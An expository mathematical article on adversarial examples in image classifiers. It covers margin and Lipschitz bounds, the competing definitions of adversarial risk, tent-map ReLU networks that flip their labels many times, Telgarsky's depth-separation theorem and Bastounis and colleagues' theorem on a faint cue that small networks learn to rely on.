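# Adversarial examples and oscillating functions: why a tiny perturbation can flip a neural network's label

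## Label flips, perturbations and what frequency means

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier mislabels, even though it is very close to a correctly labeled input and has the same true label. In the usual example, someone changes each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to notice, and an image classifier switches from the right label to a wrong one, often with high confidence. Because the same classifiers make few errors on ordinary test images, adversarial examples are a theoretical puzzle as well as a security problem.

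One possible explanation is that the network's output oscillates rapidly as the input changes. A neural network of modest size can compute a function that switches between two labels many times over a short distance, so that every input lies near a point with the other label. This does not establish that trained networks behave this way.

### The first reports

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network output that label. The search succeeded on every sample and every network they tried, including AlexNet, an image classifier with eight layers of weights. The average distortion for AlexNet was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital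 image. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, credit Biggio and colleagues with observing the phenomenon independently, and point to older work on attackers' attempts to evade spam filters.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that some adversarial examples carry over from one network to another, even when the two were trained on separate halves of the data. On handwritten digits, the smallest distortions that fooled the first network gave the second an error rate of only 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the distortion to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

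"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tentatively suggested that adversarial points are extremely rare but dense, like the rational numbers among the reals, so that one lies near virtually every test image. This would be the most extreme form of oscillation, with the label flipping over arbitrarily small distances.

### Networks, scores and margins

A classifier f assigns the label 0 or 1 to each point of the cube [0,1]^d. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point with d = 3072 coordinates. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) study two-label problems on this cube in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*.

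Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector and replaces negative entries with zero. The last layer skips the replacement and outputs a single number, the score s(x). The label is 1 if s(x) is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The entries of the matrices and constant vectors are the weights, and the list of layer widths N₀ = d, N₁, …, N_L = 1 is the architecture. An architecture's function class is the set of all functions it can compute with any choice of weights.

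Along any straight line through the cube, the score of a ReLU network is a chain of straight segments, called affine pieces. The score can cross 1/2 at most once on each piece, so a line with n pieces has at most n label flips and may have none. The classifier's frequency along the line is the number of flips per unit of distance.

An l-infinity perturbation of size ε changes no coordinate by more than ε. It can move x to any point in a cube of side 2ε centered on x, called the l-infinity ball around x. With ε = 8/255, each pixel value can change by up to eight brightness steps. The margin of x is the l-infinity distance from x to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently, so a perturbation smaller than the margin cannot flip the label.

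How small can the margin be? The answer depends on how steep the score is. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of s, the largest ratio of change in score to l-infinity change in input. Suppose y carries a different label from x. Then s(x) and s(y) lie on opposite sides of 1/2 (or one of them equals it), which gives

|s(x) − 1/2| ≤ |s(x) − s(y)| ≤ K · ‖x − y‖∞.

Dividing by K shows that every such y is at least |s(x) − 1/2| / K away. The margin is at least that large.

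Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025), in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, give the version for many classes and Euclidean distance. There the network outputs one score per class, and no perturbation shorter than m/(2L) can change the prediction, where m is the gap between the best score and the runner-up and L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole output. The factor 2 allows for the top score falling while its rival rises. (They call m the margin; it is a difference of scores, whereas the margin above is a distance in the input space.)

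The inequality gives only a lower bound on the margin, so a network with a steep score can have a small margin but does not have to. For example, suppose a network with two hidden units has a score that is 0 for x₁ up to 0.4995, rises linearly to 1 at x₁ = 0.5005, and stays there. Its Lipschitz constant K is 1000, so the inequality guarantees an input with x₁ = 0.1 a margin of only 0.0005, although the actual margin is 0.4. The size of K alone also means little, because multiplying s − 1/2 by 1000 multiplies K by 1000 without moving the decision boundary.

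K is also hard to compute for real networks. The easy route is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. Szegedy and colleagues list such bounds for the eight layers of AlexNet, ranging from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. If K were that large and the score gap were 10, the guaranteed radius would be about six millionths. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist, although small ones would rule them out. The product may be large only because the calculation is loose.

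### When a flip is a mistake

So far we have assumed nothing about the true label of x, which we write c(x). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, observed that authors disagree about what to compare with the prediction f(x′) at a perturbed point x′. Some compare it with the original prediction f(x), some with the original true label c(x), and some with the true label c(x′) at the new point. Two definitions matter most for oscillation.

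Under the label-constant definition, x has an adversarial example if f is right at x, the true label is the same throughout the ball around x, and f changes its label somewhere in that ball. Under the error-region definition, x has an adversarial example if the ball contains any point x′ with f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The two definitions agree when f is right at x and the true label is constant in the ball. Experimenters working with images usually assume the true label is constant, because an invisible change does not turn a cat into an aeroplane. This lets them judge the perturbed image by the label of the original.

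A striped target shows why the condition on the true label is needed. The cube is divided into stripes of width 0.01 along the first coordinate, and the true label alternates from stripe to stripe. With ε = 8/255, about 0.031, a perturbation can move any input into a neighbouring stripe, where the perfect classifier, f = c, correctly changes its prediction. There are no adversarial examples here under either definition, because the true label is not constant in any ball and f is never wrong. If every change of prediction counted as a failure, the perfect classifier would count as vulnerable at every input.

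By contrast, the constant classifier f = 0 never changes its prediction, so it is perfectly robust by the crude count, yet for this target every ball contains a point that it gets wrong.

With wider stripes, both cases occur. If the stripes are 0.25 wide, about 81% of the cube lies more than ε from every stripe boundary. A label flip within ε of one of those inputs is a mistake under either definition. For inputs closer to a boundary, one has to check c(x′).

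Gourdeau and colleagues make the same point with parity functions on strings of bits, where the true label says whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Changing any one of those bits changes the true label. The exact parity function therefore fails on every input if its prediction at x′ has to match the original label c(x), but never fails if the prediction has to match c(x′). According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), as the ball grows to fill the whole space, the ideal classifier becomes a constant function under the first definition and the exact target under the second.

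The definitions can also disagree in less contrived settings. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output 1 only when every bit in a given list is 1. Suppose the true rule uses 2 bits and the learned rule uses the same 2 plus 18 more. It takes about ten bit flips to change the learned rule's output on a random string, but on average only about one to reach a string on which the rule is wrong. The learned rule would therefore look robust in a study that tracked only changes in prediction.

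*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proposes counting only perturbations that preserve the true label, and shows that the older definition causes no problem where the best possible decision rule is constant near each point. Theorems differ on whether they require the true label to stay the same, which affects how they should be read. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) say that a point from class c has an adversarial example if some point within ε receives another label, even if the true class there is no longer c. On the narrow stripes, their definition would count a perfect classifier's correct label changes as adversarial examples.

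### Three meanings of "high frequency"

The phrase "high frequency" turns up often in this literature, and it covers three different situations.

A label flip from a tiny perturbation can mean that the network's output oscillates as the input changes. In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) use "response frequency" to mean how rapidly a network's output varies as the pixel values change. If the response has strong high-frequency components, a small change in one pixel may cause a large change in the output, and they name adversarial examples as a possible result. Small ReLU networks can reach very high response frequencies by composing a sawtooth function with itself.

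An adversarial example can also arise because the true labelling oscillates and the network does not follow. The extreme case is the constant classifier on narrow stripes, which has errors near every input because the true label changes near every input. Xu and colleagues found that gradient training tends to fit the slowly varying parts of a function first, which makes this failure plausible for rapidly varying targets. They use this finding to explain why networks generalise badly on parity. Remedies for an oscillating network, such as penalising steepness, would make this problem worse.

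Image frequency describes how finely a pattern varies across the pixels of one picture, and is not a property of either function. A uniform grey has none, a sharp edge has a good deal, and a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard has as much as the grid allows. A perturbation with high image frequency can flip the label even if the classifier doesn't oscillate. For example, if the score is a weighted sum of pixels with checkerboard weights, the most damaging perturbation is a checkerboard, and the label flips at most once as it is added. Conversely, suppose the label depends only on average brightness, in alternating bands of width 0.01. Brightening the whole picture evenly by 8/255 flips the label at least three times if no pixel is clipped at white, even though the perturbation has no spatial pattern. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found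 that the image frequency of adversarial perturbations depends on the dataset, so it is a poor guide to whether the classifier oscillates.

### A classifier that never oscillates

A tiny perturbation can flip the label even when the classifier is linear and so does not oscillate. Let w be a vector of d entries, each +1/√d or −1/√d, so that w has length 1, and let the classifier output 1 when w·x exceeds a threshold b. The label flips at most once along any line.

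Now add ε to every coordinate where w is positive and subtract ε where it is negative. Each coordinate contributes ε/√d to the change in w·x, and there are d of them:

w·η = d · ε/√d = ε√d.

For d = 3072 and ε = 8/255 this comes to about 1.74. The right perturbation can therefore move any input whose w·x is less than 1.74 from the threshold to the other side, provided no pixel leaves its permitted range. If the pixel values were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, w·x would have a standard deviation of about 0.29, so 1.74 would be about six standard deviations. Real images have correlated pixels, so the spread depends on the pattern in w, but the shift in w·x still grows with √d while the change to each pixel stays fixed.

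If random noise moves each coordinate by ε with a random sign, the contributions mostly cancel and w·x typically moves by about ε, which is 55 times less than under an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that the chance of random noise pushing a point across a nearby flat boundary shrinks exponentially with dimension. They also tested two-class problems from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. In the median problem, about 90% of test images had an adversarial example. They tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to five times as long as the adversarial one, on each of those images, and at least one changed the answer for only 2.6% of them. So the fact that random sampling rarely finds adversarial points is not evidence that they sit in tiny scattered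 pockets.

The flip in this calculation is an adversarial example only if the true label stays the same. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten threes from sevens, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they perturbed the images by 0.25 along the signs of the classifier's weights, the error rate rose to 99%. The perturbation is large, but the images are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the digits easily. Szegedy and colleagues had already reported similar results. A linear digit classifier failed at an average distortion of 0.062, and two networks with hidden layers failed at 0.058 and 0.065.

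Oscillation can thus be enough to produce adversarial examples, as when a network's predicted label alternates in narrow stripes across a region where the true label is constant. Adversarial examples can also occur without oscillation.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is the main cause in deep networks too. They rejected the comparison with the rationals because, when they moved an image steadily along the perturbation direction, the wrong labels filled broad unbroken stretches. That would also help to explain why different networks share adversarial examples. The argument assumes that a network is close to linear around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by computing exactly where the affine pieces lie between an image and its adversarial version, and found that the path crosses many of them. This is evidence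 against the linear explanation as stated, but it does not support the oscillation account, because a score can change slope many times and still cross the threshold only once.

Researchers still disagree about whether the adversarial examples of trained networks come from the function class, the data or the training method. Bastounis and colleagues attribute them to fixing the architecture before the data are known, and Shafahi and colleagues attribute them to the data distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, unlike linear ones, can represent functions that resist perturbation, but that standard training does not require them to learn such a function.

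## Small networks built by hand to oscillate

The function class can be the cause of adversarial examples only if a network of modest size can flip its label many times over a short distance. A construction with two ReLU units per layer can do this. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) uses it to prove that a deep network with few units can label points that a shallow network needs a huge number of units to label.

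### The tent map

For x between 0 and 1, the tent map is

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Up to x = 1/2, only the first term is active, and T rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2. After that, the second term adds −4 to the slope, so T falls with slope −2 and returns to 0 at x = 1.

Since the output of T stays between 0 and 1, it can go back into T. T^k means T applied k times in a row. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so the graph of T² over this half is a complete tent at half the width. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls from 1 back to 0, so the graph is the same tent traced backwards, which looks the same because the tent is symmetric. In the same way, the graph of T^(k+1) consists of two half-width copies of the graph of T^k side by side.

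Each composition therefore doubles the number of teeth. T^k has 2^(k−1) teeth, each with a rising and a falling side, which makes 2^k affine pieces of width 2^−k. The score rises from 0 to 1 or falls from 1 to 0 on every piece, so the slope is 2^k or −2^k. Telgarsky's later *Deep learning theory lecture notes* express T^k(x) as T applied to the fractional part of 2^(k−1)·x.

Now let the classifier output 1 when T^k(x) is at least 1/2. The score passes 1/2 in the middle of each piece, so the label flips at the points

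(2j + 1)/2^(k+1), for j = 0, 1, …, 2^k − 1.

The label flips 2^k times on [0,1]. Neighbouring flips are 2^−k apart, and the first and last are 2^−(k+1) from the ends of the interval. Every point is therefore within 2^−(k+1) of a flip, and a uniformly random point is 2^−(k+2) from the nearest one on average.

As a network, this takes k hidden layers of two units each. The first hidden layer computes u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(x − 1/2). Each later hidden layer does the same with h = 2u − 4v in place of x, where u and v are the previous layer's outputs, and the output layer computes 2u − 4v from the last pair. (Telgarsky counts 2k layers because his version puts an extra ReLU after each tent, which makes no difference on [0,1].) Doubling the number of flips takes two more units. If a network may also use the ceiling function, which rounds up to the next whole number, its size does not have to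 grow with the number of flips.

### Eight units and twenty units

With k = 4, the network has eight hidden units and 25 weights. Its score has eight teeth and a slope of 16, and the label flips at 1/32, 3/32, 5/32 and so on up to 31/32. Every point of [0,1] is therefore within 1/32 (0.03125) of a flip, so a perturbation of 8/255 (about 0.03137) is just large enough to change the label at any point.

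A perturbation of 8/255 can change the prediction at every input, including the first peak, x = 1/16, which is one of the worst cases for an attacker. Moving the input by 1/32 from this peak lowers the score from 1 to exactly 1/2, where the label is still 1. The remaining 0.00012 of the perturbation lowers the score to 0.498, and the label becomes 0.

In this example, the margin guaranteed by the Lipschitz inequality, |s(x) − 1/2| / K with K = 16, equals the true margin everywhere, because the score changes at its maximum slope all the way to the nearest flip. Multiplying separate bounds for each layer would give a constant 81 times too large, since each tent contributes a factor of 2 + 4 = 6 and 6⁴ = 1296.

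With k = 10, the network has 20 hidden units, its output has 512 teeth, and its label flips 1024 times. Every point is within 1/2048 of a flip, which is about an eighth of one brightness step in a digital image. Perturbations of up to 8/255 in either direction cover a range containing about 64 flips.

Digital rounding can hide these finer flips, though. Suppose x is a single pixel that can take only the 256 values i/255. T^10 depends on the fractional part of 512i/255, which equals the fractional part of 2i/255 because 510i/255 is a whole number. So T^10 agrees with T^2 at every value the pixel can take, and stepping through all 256 values would reveal four flips instead of 1024. The eight-unit network avoids this problem because its flips are almost sixteen brightness steps apart, so moving eight whole steps towards the nearest flip still crosses it.

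### From one coordinate to an image

The simplest way to reach d dimensions is to apply T^k to the first coordinate and ignore the rest. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) uses this construction. Every input is then within 2^−(k+1) of a point where the label flips, but only the first pixel affects the label.

Feeding in the mean m of all the coordinates is closer to how an image attack works. The first layer gives each coordinate the weight 1/d, and the score is T^k(m). Adding ε to every coordinate raises m by exactly ε, so the l-infinity distance to the nearest flip is again at most 2^−(k+1), provided every coordinate stays between 0 and 1. Eight hidden units are enough for a uniform brightness change of 8/255 to flip the label of a colour image with 3072 coordinates.

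Pixels that are already black or white can move only one way. Even so, darkening by ε lowers m by at least εm, and brightening by ε raises it by at least ε(1 − m). If the nearest flips are a distance a below m and b above it, with a + b = 2^−k, then the smaller of a/m and b/(1 − m) is at most 2^−k. The worst-case distance therefore at most doubles, and adding one more tent offsets this.

Random noise of the same size hardly moves the mean, just as it hardly moved the score of the linear classifier.

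The factor √d appears when the network projects the image x onto a dense unit vector u, whose entries are each 1/√d or −1/√d. An l-infinity perturbation of size ε can then change u·x by ε√d, as with the linear classifier.

Suppose the label flips every 1/16 along u, measured in Euclidean distance. An input halfway between two flips is 1/32 from each in Euclidean distance, but only 1/(32√d), or about 0.00056, in l-infinity distance, which is a seventh of a brightness step. If u points along a single coordinate, u·x changes by at most ε, so the factor of √d disappears.

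The network needs extra layers to gain this factor. Over the whole cube, u·x covers an interval of length √d, about 55.4, but the tent network oscillates only for inputs between 0 and 1. So it has to shift u·x and shrink it, say by a factor of 64, and then needs six more tents to bring the flips back to a spacing of 1/16. The network then has ten tents and twenty units instead of four and eight. Shrinking by exactly √d and adding no tents would give the mean construction again, with some pixels inverted.

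### When the flips are mistakes

Suppose the true label is 0 everywhere. The classifier T^k(x) ≥ 1/2 is then wrong on half of [0,1], which makes it a poor model of an image classifier that gets nearly all of its test images right. Raising the threshold to 0.99 gives a better model. T^k(x) is uniformly distributed on [0,1] when x is, so the new classifier is wrong on only 1% of the interval, in thin strips around the peaks.

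With k = 5 and an output layer that subtracts 0.49, the label is 1 only where T⁵(x) is at least 0.99. This network has ten hidden units and is right on 99% of inputs. The inputs furthest from an error are the troughs, at a distance of 0.99/32 ≈ 0.0309, which is less than 8/255. So every input that the network labels correctly has an adversarial example, under both the label-constant and the error-region definition. With a larger k and a threshold closer to 1, the errors become rarer and closer together. Such networks come about as close as a finite network can to the rare but dense adversarial points that Szegedy and colleagues had in mind.

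If the true labels alternate in stripes that match the teeth, the original classifier, with its threshold at 1/2, labels every point correctly, so none of its flips is a mistake. Telgarsky's theorem is about such striped targets.

### Counting affine pieces

To show that shallow networks cannot keep up, Telgarsky counts affine pieces. Let f have a pieces and g have b pieces.

The sum f + g can change slope only where f or g does. There are at most (a − 1) + (b − 1) such places, so f + g has at most a + b − 1 pieces. Telgarsky uses the simpler bound a + b.

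If f has a linear pieces and g has b, the composition f(g(x)) has at most ab. Each piece of g is linear, so it passes each breakpoint of f at most once, and the composition has at most a pieces there. The total reaches ab only if every piece of g covers every piece of f, which seldom happens. Each half of the tent covers all of [0,1], so composing with a tent doubles the number of pieces every time.

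Each unit in the network adds up the outputs of at most m units from the previous layer and applies a ReLU, which has two linear pieces. If each incoming function has at most N pieces, the unit's output has at most 2mN. After l layers of m units, an output therefore has at most (2m)^l pieces, a bound that grows polynomially with width but exponentially with depth.

A single hidden layer produces fewer pieces than the formula suggests. Each unit adds at most one breakpoint, so 100 units give at most 101 pieces. To reproduce T^10 exactly on [0,1], one hidden layer needs at least 1023 units, one for each breakpoint, whereas the deep network has twenty.

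### Telgarsky's theorem

Exact reproduction is a lot to ask, and the theorem asks only for the right labels on a finite set of points. Take n = 2^k points i/2^k, for i from 0 to n − 1, and give them the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. T^k equals 0 at the even points and 1 at the odd ones, so the tent network makes no errors. Telgarsky proved that every ReLU network with l layers of at most m units gets at least one sixth of the points wrong if

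m ≤ 2^((k−3)/l − 1).

For k = 43 and two layers, the right-hand side is 2^19, so even 524,288 units per layer are too few. The tent network needs 86 hidden units in total.

The proof first shows that any function with t affine pieces has an error of at least (n − 4t)/(3n) on the n points. Such a function splits the line into at most 2t intervals on which the predicted label is constant. The intervals with only one or two points contain at most 4t points in total, so at least n − 4t points lie in intervals with three or more. The true labels alternate within each of these intervals while the prediction stays the same, so at least a third of these points get the wrong label. The condition on m ensures that t = (2m)^l is at most n/8, so the error is at least 1/6.

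For n = 1024 and one hidden layer of 100 units, t = 101 gives an error of at least 620/3072, or about 20%, while the general formula, with t = 200, would give only 7%. The bound can be raised further. Telgarsky's count of 2t intervals allows the function to jump, but a ReLU network is continuous and changes label at most once per piece, which leaves at most 102 intervals. An interval with r points contains at least (r − 1)/2 errors, so the network makes at least (1024 − 102)/2 = 461 errors, or 45%, which is barely better than guessing.

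The 2016 paper extends the result from a finite set of points to the average over the whole cube. For every k, Telgarsky gives a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units whose output differs on average by at least 1/64 from the output of any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units. The version in *Deep learning theory lecture notes* replaces k³ with k² and 1/64 with 1/32. Both results require evenly spaced teeth. Composing the smooth map 4x(1 − x) with itself produces just as many peaks, but they bunch up, so the constant would shrink as the depth grows.

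However, a small network that can produce very fine regular stripes cannot produce every fine pattern. In the same paper, Telgarsky shows that a network with few weights must fail on most random labellings of a large enough set of points. For k = 30, the network has 60 hidden units and 181 weights, and with the right weights it perfectly labels about a billion points whose labels alternate. Telgarsky's bound implies that about 22 million points with random labels are enough to force the same architecture to an error rate of at least a quarter, with high probability, whatever the weights.

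### What the oscillation costs in weights

The theorem measures a network's size by its number of units. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) instead uses a norm on the function the network computes, and with this measure the advantage of depth almost vanishes.

The result for the sawtooth concerns ReLU networks with one input x between −1 and 1. The starting functions are wx + b, with w and b both between −1 and 1. The unit ball for depth 2 contains all sums v₁·ReLU(f₁) + v₂·ReLU(f₂) + … of these functions, with any number of terms, in which the absolute values of the vᵢ add up to at most 1. It also contains the limits of such sums. Each further layer's ball is built the same way from the functions in the previous ball. The norm of a function is the factor by which the ball has to be scaled to include it. For ReLU networks this is the path norm, which is calculated by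 multiplying the absolute weights along each route from input to output, adding up the products, and taking the smallest total among all networks of that depth that compute the function.

In a network with one hidden layer, a kink that changes the slope by a given amount needs output weights of at least that size, so the sum of all absolute slope changes cannot exceed the norm. In a deeper network, a ReLU can also create new kinks where its input crosses zero. To account for these, Nakhleh and Nowak add two terms to the sum, for the values and slopes at the two ends of the interval, and prove that a ReLU never increases this larger total. The starting functions have a total of at most 2, and weighted sums cannot raise it above that. The absolute slope changes of a function with norm 1 therefore add up to at most 2 at any depth.

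The sawtooth T^k has 2^k − 1 kinks between 0 and 1, and the slope changes by 2·2^k at each. Its norm is therefore at least

(2^k − 1) · 2^k

for every depth from 2 upwards. This is 240 for k = 4 and 1,047,552 for k = 10. A network with one hidden layer and one unit per kink needs at most about twice as much, so depth can save a factor of 2 at best.

The hand-built network needs weights as large as 2 and −4 to stretch the graph back to full height after each fold. Nakhleh and Nowak show that if each tent is instead scaled down to less than half its height, its output stays below 1/2 and never reaches the falling side of the next tent. Composing such tents yields a single tent that gets smaller with each layer.

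The sum of squared weights, another measure of weight size, grows only in proportion to k. Leaving out the constant terms, it is 142 for the eight-unit network and 382 for the twenty-unit one. Weight decay, a common training penalty, keeps this sum small. Nakhleh and Nowak object that the sum doesn't reflect how weights compound across layers. For example, doubling every weight in a network with ten layers of weights multiplies the output by 1024 but the sum of squares only by 4. Still, people use weight decay in practice, and depth can greatly reduce the sum of squares a network needs. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) describes families of functions for which a three-layer network needs a sum of squares that grows polynomially with the input dimension, while a two-layer network needs one that grows exponentially, even at infinite width.

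The norm result also holds for functions of many inputs. Here the inputs lie in the Euclidean unit ball, the first-layer weight vectors have length at most 1, and the constant terms are between −1 and 1. If a function's slope changes add up to more than 2 along any line through the centre, the function lies outside the norm's unit ball at every depth.

But the norm applies to the score, while adversarial examples depend on the label. Shrinking the swings of T^10 around 1/2 by a factor of a million brings the norm below 3 and keeps the scores within about half a millionth of 1/2, but leaves all 1024 flips in place. A limit on the norm therefore rules out frequent flips only if the score must also move well away from 1/2 between flips, as it does when training rewards confident predictions.

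In *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, Telgarsky considers it unlikely that gradient descent finds these constructions. He also cites preliminary work by Hanin and Rolnick from 2019 indicating that networks close to their random starting weights have far fewer affine pieces than the counting rules allow. Experiments that train sawtooth networks or add noise to their weights test more directly whether gradient descent would find them.

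## The ceiling-function theorem on networks of fixed size

The tent networks show how often a small ReLU network can flip its label. Bastounis and colleagues start from the fact that a ReLU network's size also limits the number of flips. They built a classification problem in which the true label flips more often than the limit allows, and added a faint cue that lets a small network classify every data point correctly anyway. A tiny perturbation removes the cue, and the network then makes mistakes. This result is their Theorem 2.2, which they offer as a reason why deep learning produces unstable classifiers.

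The adversarial examples in this problem come from a network that oscillates too little, and a network with more flips could avoid them.

### The target and the data

The ceiling ⌈z⌉ is the smallest whole number that is at least z, so ⌈2.5⌉ = 3. For a constant a between 1/2 and 1, the true label is

f_a(x) = 1 if ⌈a/x₁⌉ is odd, and 0 otherwise.

The label depends only on the first coordinate, x₁. As x₁ falls towards 0, a/x₁ grows without limit, and the label flips at x₁ = a, a/2, a/3 and so on. There are infinitely many flips, and they get closer together near 0.

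The data consist of one point for each k = 1, 2, 3, …, with

x₁ = a/(k + 1 − κ), x₂ = δ if k is even and 0 if k is odd,

and every other coordinate equal to 0. The constant κ lies between 1/4 and 3/4 and keeps each point away from the flips on either side. Since a/x₁ = k + 1 − κ, its ceiling is k + 1, so the true label is 1 for even k and 0 for odd k. The second coordinate therefore equals δ exactly when the label is 1. This is the cue.

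For a = 1 and κ = 1/2, the points look like this:

| k | x₁ | x₂ | ⌈1/x₁⌉ | True label | Distance to nearest true flip | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 19.1% |
| 2 | 2/5 = 0.400 | δ | 3 | 1 | 1/15 ≈ 0.067 | 19.1% |
| 3 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1/28 ≈ 0.036 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 2/9 ≈ 0.222 | δ | 5 | 1 | 1/45 ≈ 0.022 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 2/21 ≈ 0.095 | δ | 11 | 1 | 1/231 ≈ 0.0043 | 1.7% |
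| 100 | 2/201 ≈ 0.010 | δ | 101 | 1 | 1/20,301 ≈ 0.00005 | 0.05% |

The distance to the nearest flip is 1/((2k + 1)(k + 1)), so it shrinks roughly as 1/(2k²). From k = 4 onwards, a perturbation of 8/255 can change the true label.

The probabilities in the last column come in equal pairs, with points 2j − 1 and 2j each having probability j^(−3/2)/(2Z), where Z = 1 + 2^(−3/2) + 3^(−3/2) + … ≈ 2.612. (The final proof omits the factor 2, so its probabilities would add up to 2, but the lemma behind it has the right formula.) The distribution has a heavy tail. About 52% of samples have k of at most 4, but 11% have k above 100 and 1% have k above 10,000.

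The tail matters because it determines how many distinct points the sample contains, and only a sample with many distinct points can require more flips than a network of fixed size can make. Here the number of distinct points among n samples grows as n^(2/3), and 1,000 samples contain about 180 of them on average. If the probability instead halved from each k to the next, a million samples would contain only about twenty distinct points, and a small network could fit them all using x₁ alone.

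### What the theorem states

The theorem fixes the target f_a first, then a norm for measuring perturbations and a size ε > 0, and then a distribution that depends on ε. For the l-infinity norm, δ = ε/2. If ε = 8/255, the second pixel is therefore four brightness steps above black in every data point with label 1 and black in every point with label 0.

Only after that come the architecture, with at least one hidden layer, and the samples. Let N₁, …, N_(L−1) be the widths of the hidden layers, p the permitted chance of failure, and q the number of data points that are to have adversarial examples. There are r training samples and s validation samples, all independent draws, and together they must satisfy condition (2.3):

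r + s ≥ C · max{ p^(−3), q^(3/2) · [(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)⋯(N_(L−1) + 1)]^(3/2) }.

C is a constant that does not depend on the other quantities. Let M be the larger of r and s, and let R = (p/(CM))⁴. With probability above 1 − p, three statements hold simultaneously.

(i) Any two distinct training points are at least 2R apart, and the true label is constant within R of each training point. The same holds for the validation points. For every cost function that is zero only when all outputs equal the labels, some network with the given architecture minimises the training cost and correctly classifies every training and validation point.

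(ii) For any choice of weights in that architecture, there is a single perturbation η such that the network's score at x + η differs from f_a(x + η) by at least 1/2 for at least q data points x. The perturbation is smaller than ε and changes at most two coordinates. Uncountably many perturbations have these properties, and passing the score through a monotone function, such as a threshold, does not remove the errors.

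(iii) If ε is at most R, there is a ReLU network ψ, with a different architecture, that equals f_a throughout the l-infinity ball of radius ε around every data point.

Part (ii) compares the network's label with the true label at the perturbed point, as the error-region definition does. It also covers networks that already misclassify some of the data, for which an error near a data point is unsurprising. The interesting case is a network that classifies all the data correctly.

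The theorem fixes f_a and the distribution before the architecture is chosen, so one problem defeats every architecture, provided the sample is large enough. Bastounis and colleagues contrast this with the no-free-lunch theorem, under which each learning algorithm has its own bad problem. They also stress that there are uncountably many such targets and distributions. This family is narrower than its size suggests, because the targets differ only in a and, for a given ε, the distributions differ only in κ. Changing either constant within its interval only shifts the same points and flips slightly.

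### Why a small network has to use the cue

For part (i), one hidden unit is enough. It computes ReLU(x₂/δ), which is 1 at every even point and 0 at every odd one. Any further layers pass the value along, and any further units do nothing. This network labels all of the infinitely many data points correctly and has zero training cost, although it does not use x₁, the only coordinate that determines the label.

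For part (ii), set x₂ to 0 at every data point. The true labels stay the same because f_a does not depend on x₂. All the points now lie on one line, ordered by x₁, and their labels alternate.

Counting affine pieces layer by layer shows that the score has at most (N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)⋯(N_(L−1) + 1) pieces on this line. For two hidden layers of 100 units each, the limit is 10,201, which is tighter than the 40,000 from Telgarsky's general counting rule.

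For example, suppose a network with one hidden layer of three units correctly labels the points k = 1 to 100. Subtracting δ from the second coordinate of each even point moves it onto the line, where the odd points already are. The network has at most four pieces on this line, so its label can flip at most four times along it. The network still labels the odd points 0, so an even point that keeps its label 1 needs a flip on either side, except k = 100, which needs only one. At most two even points can therefore keep their label, and this same perturbation changes at least 48 of the 50 from 1 to 0.

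Bastounis and colleagues handle the general case with a pigeonhole argument. If the sample contains enough alternating points, some run of at least 6q consecutive ones falls on a single affine piece. A threshold cuts this run into at most two blocks with constant predictions. Since the true labels alternate, at least 2q predictions are wrong. Each error is at either an even point, which the perturbation moved by δ, or an odd point, which was already on the line. At least q errors are in the same group, and the same perturbation works for every point in a group.

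To get uncountably many perturbations, the proof also shifts x₁ by a tiny amount ω. Because ω is less than R, this shift is too small to change the true label.

A random sample skips many values of k, so two neighbours in the sample may both be even or both odd. Because the two points in each pair have equal probability, if the sample contains only one of them, it is equally likely to be the odd one or the even one. As a result, more than a fifth of the neighbouring points in the sample have different labels, except with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of distinct points.

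The network ψ in part (iii) uses only x₁ and has one hidden layer. It stays at 0 around the odd points and has a bump around each even point, with sloping sides and a flat top at height 1. Each bump takes four ReLU units. The proof puts a bump at every even k up to about C(M/p)², whether or not the sample contains that point. For 1,000 samples and p = 0.1, this would take about 8 × 10¹⁴ hidden units, while bumps at only the sampled even points would take about 350.

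### The cue as an unstable feature

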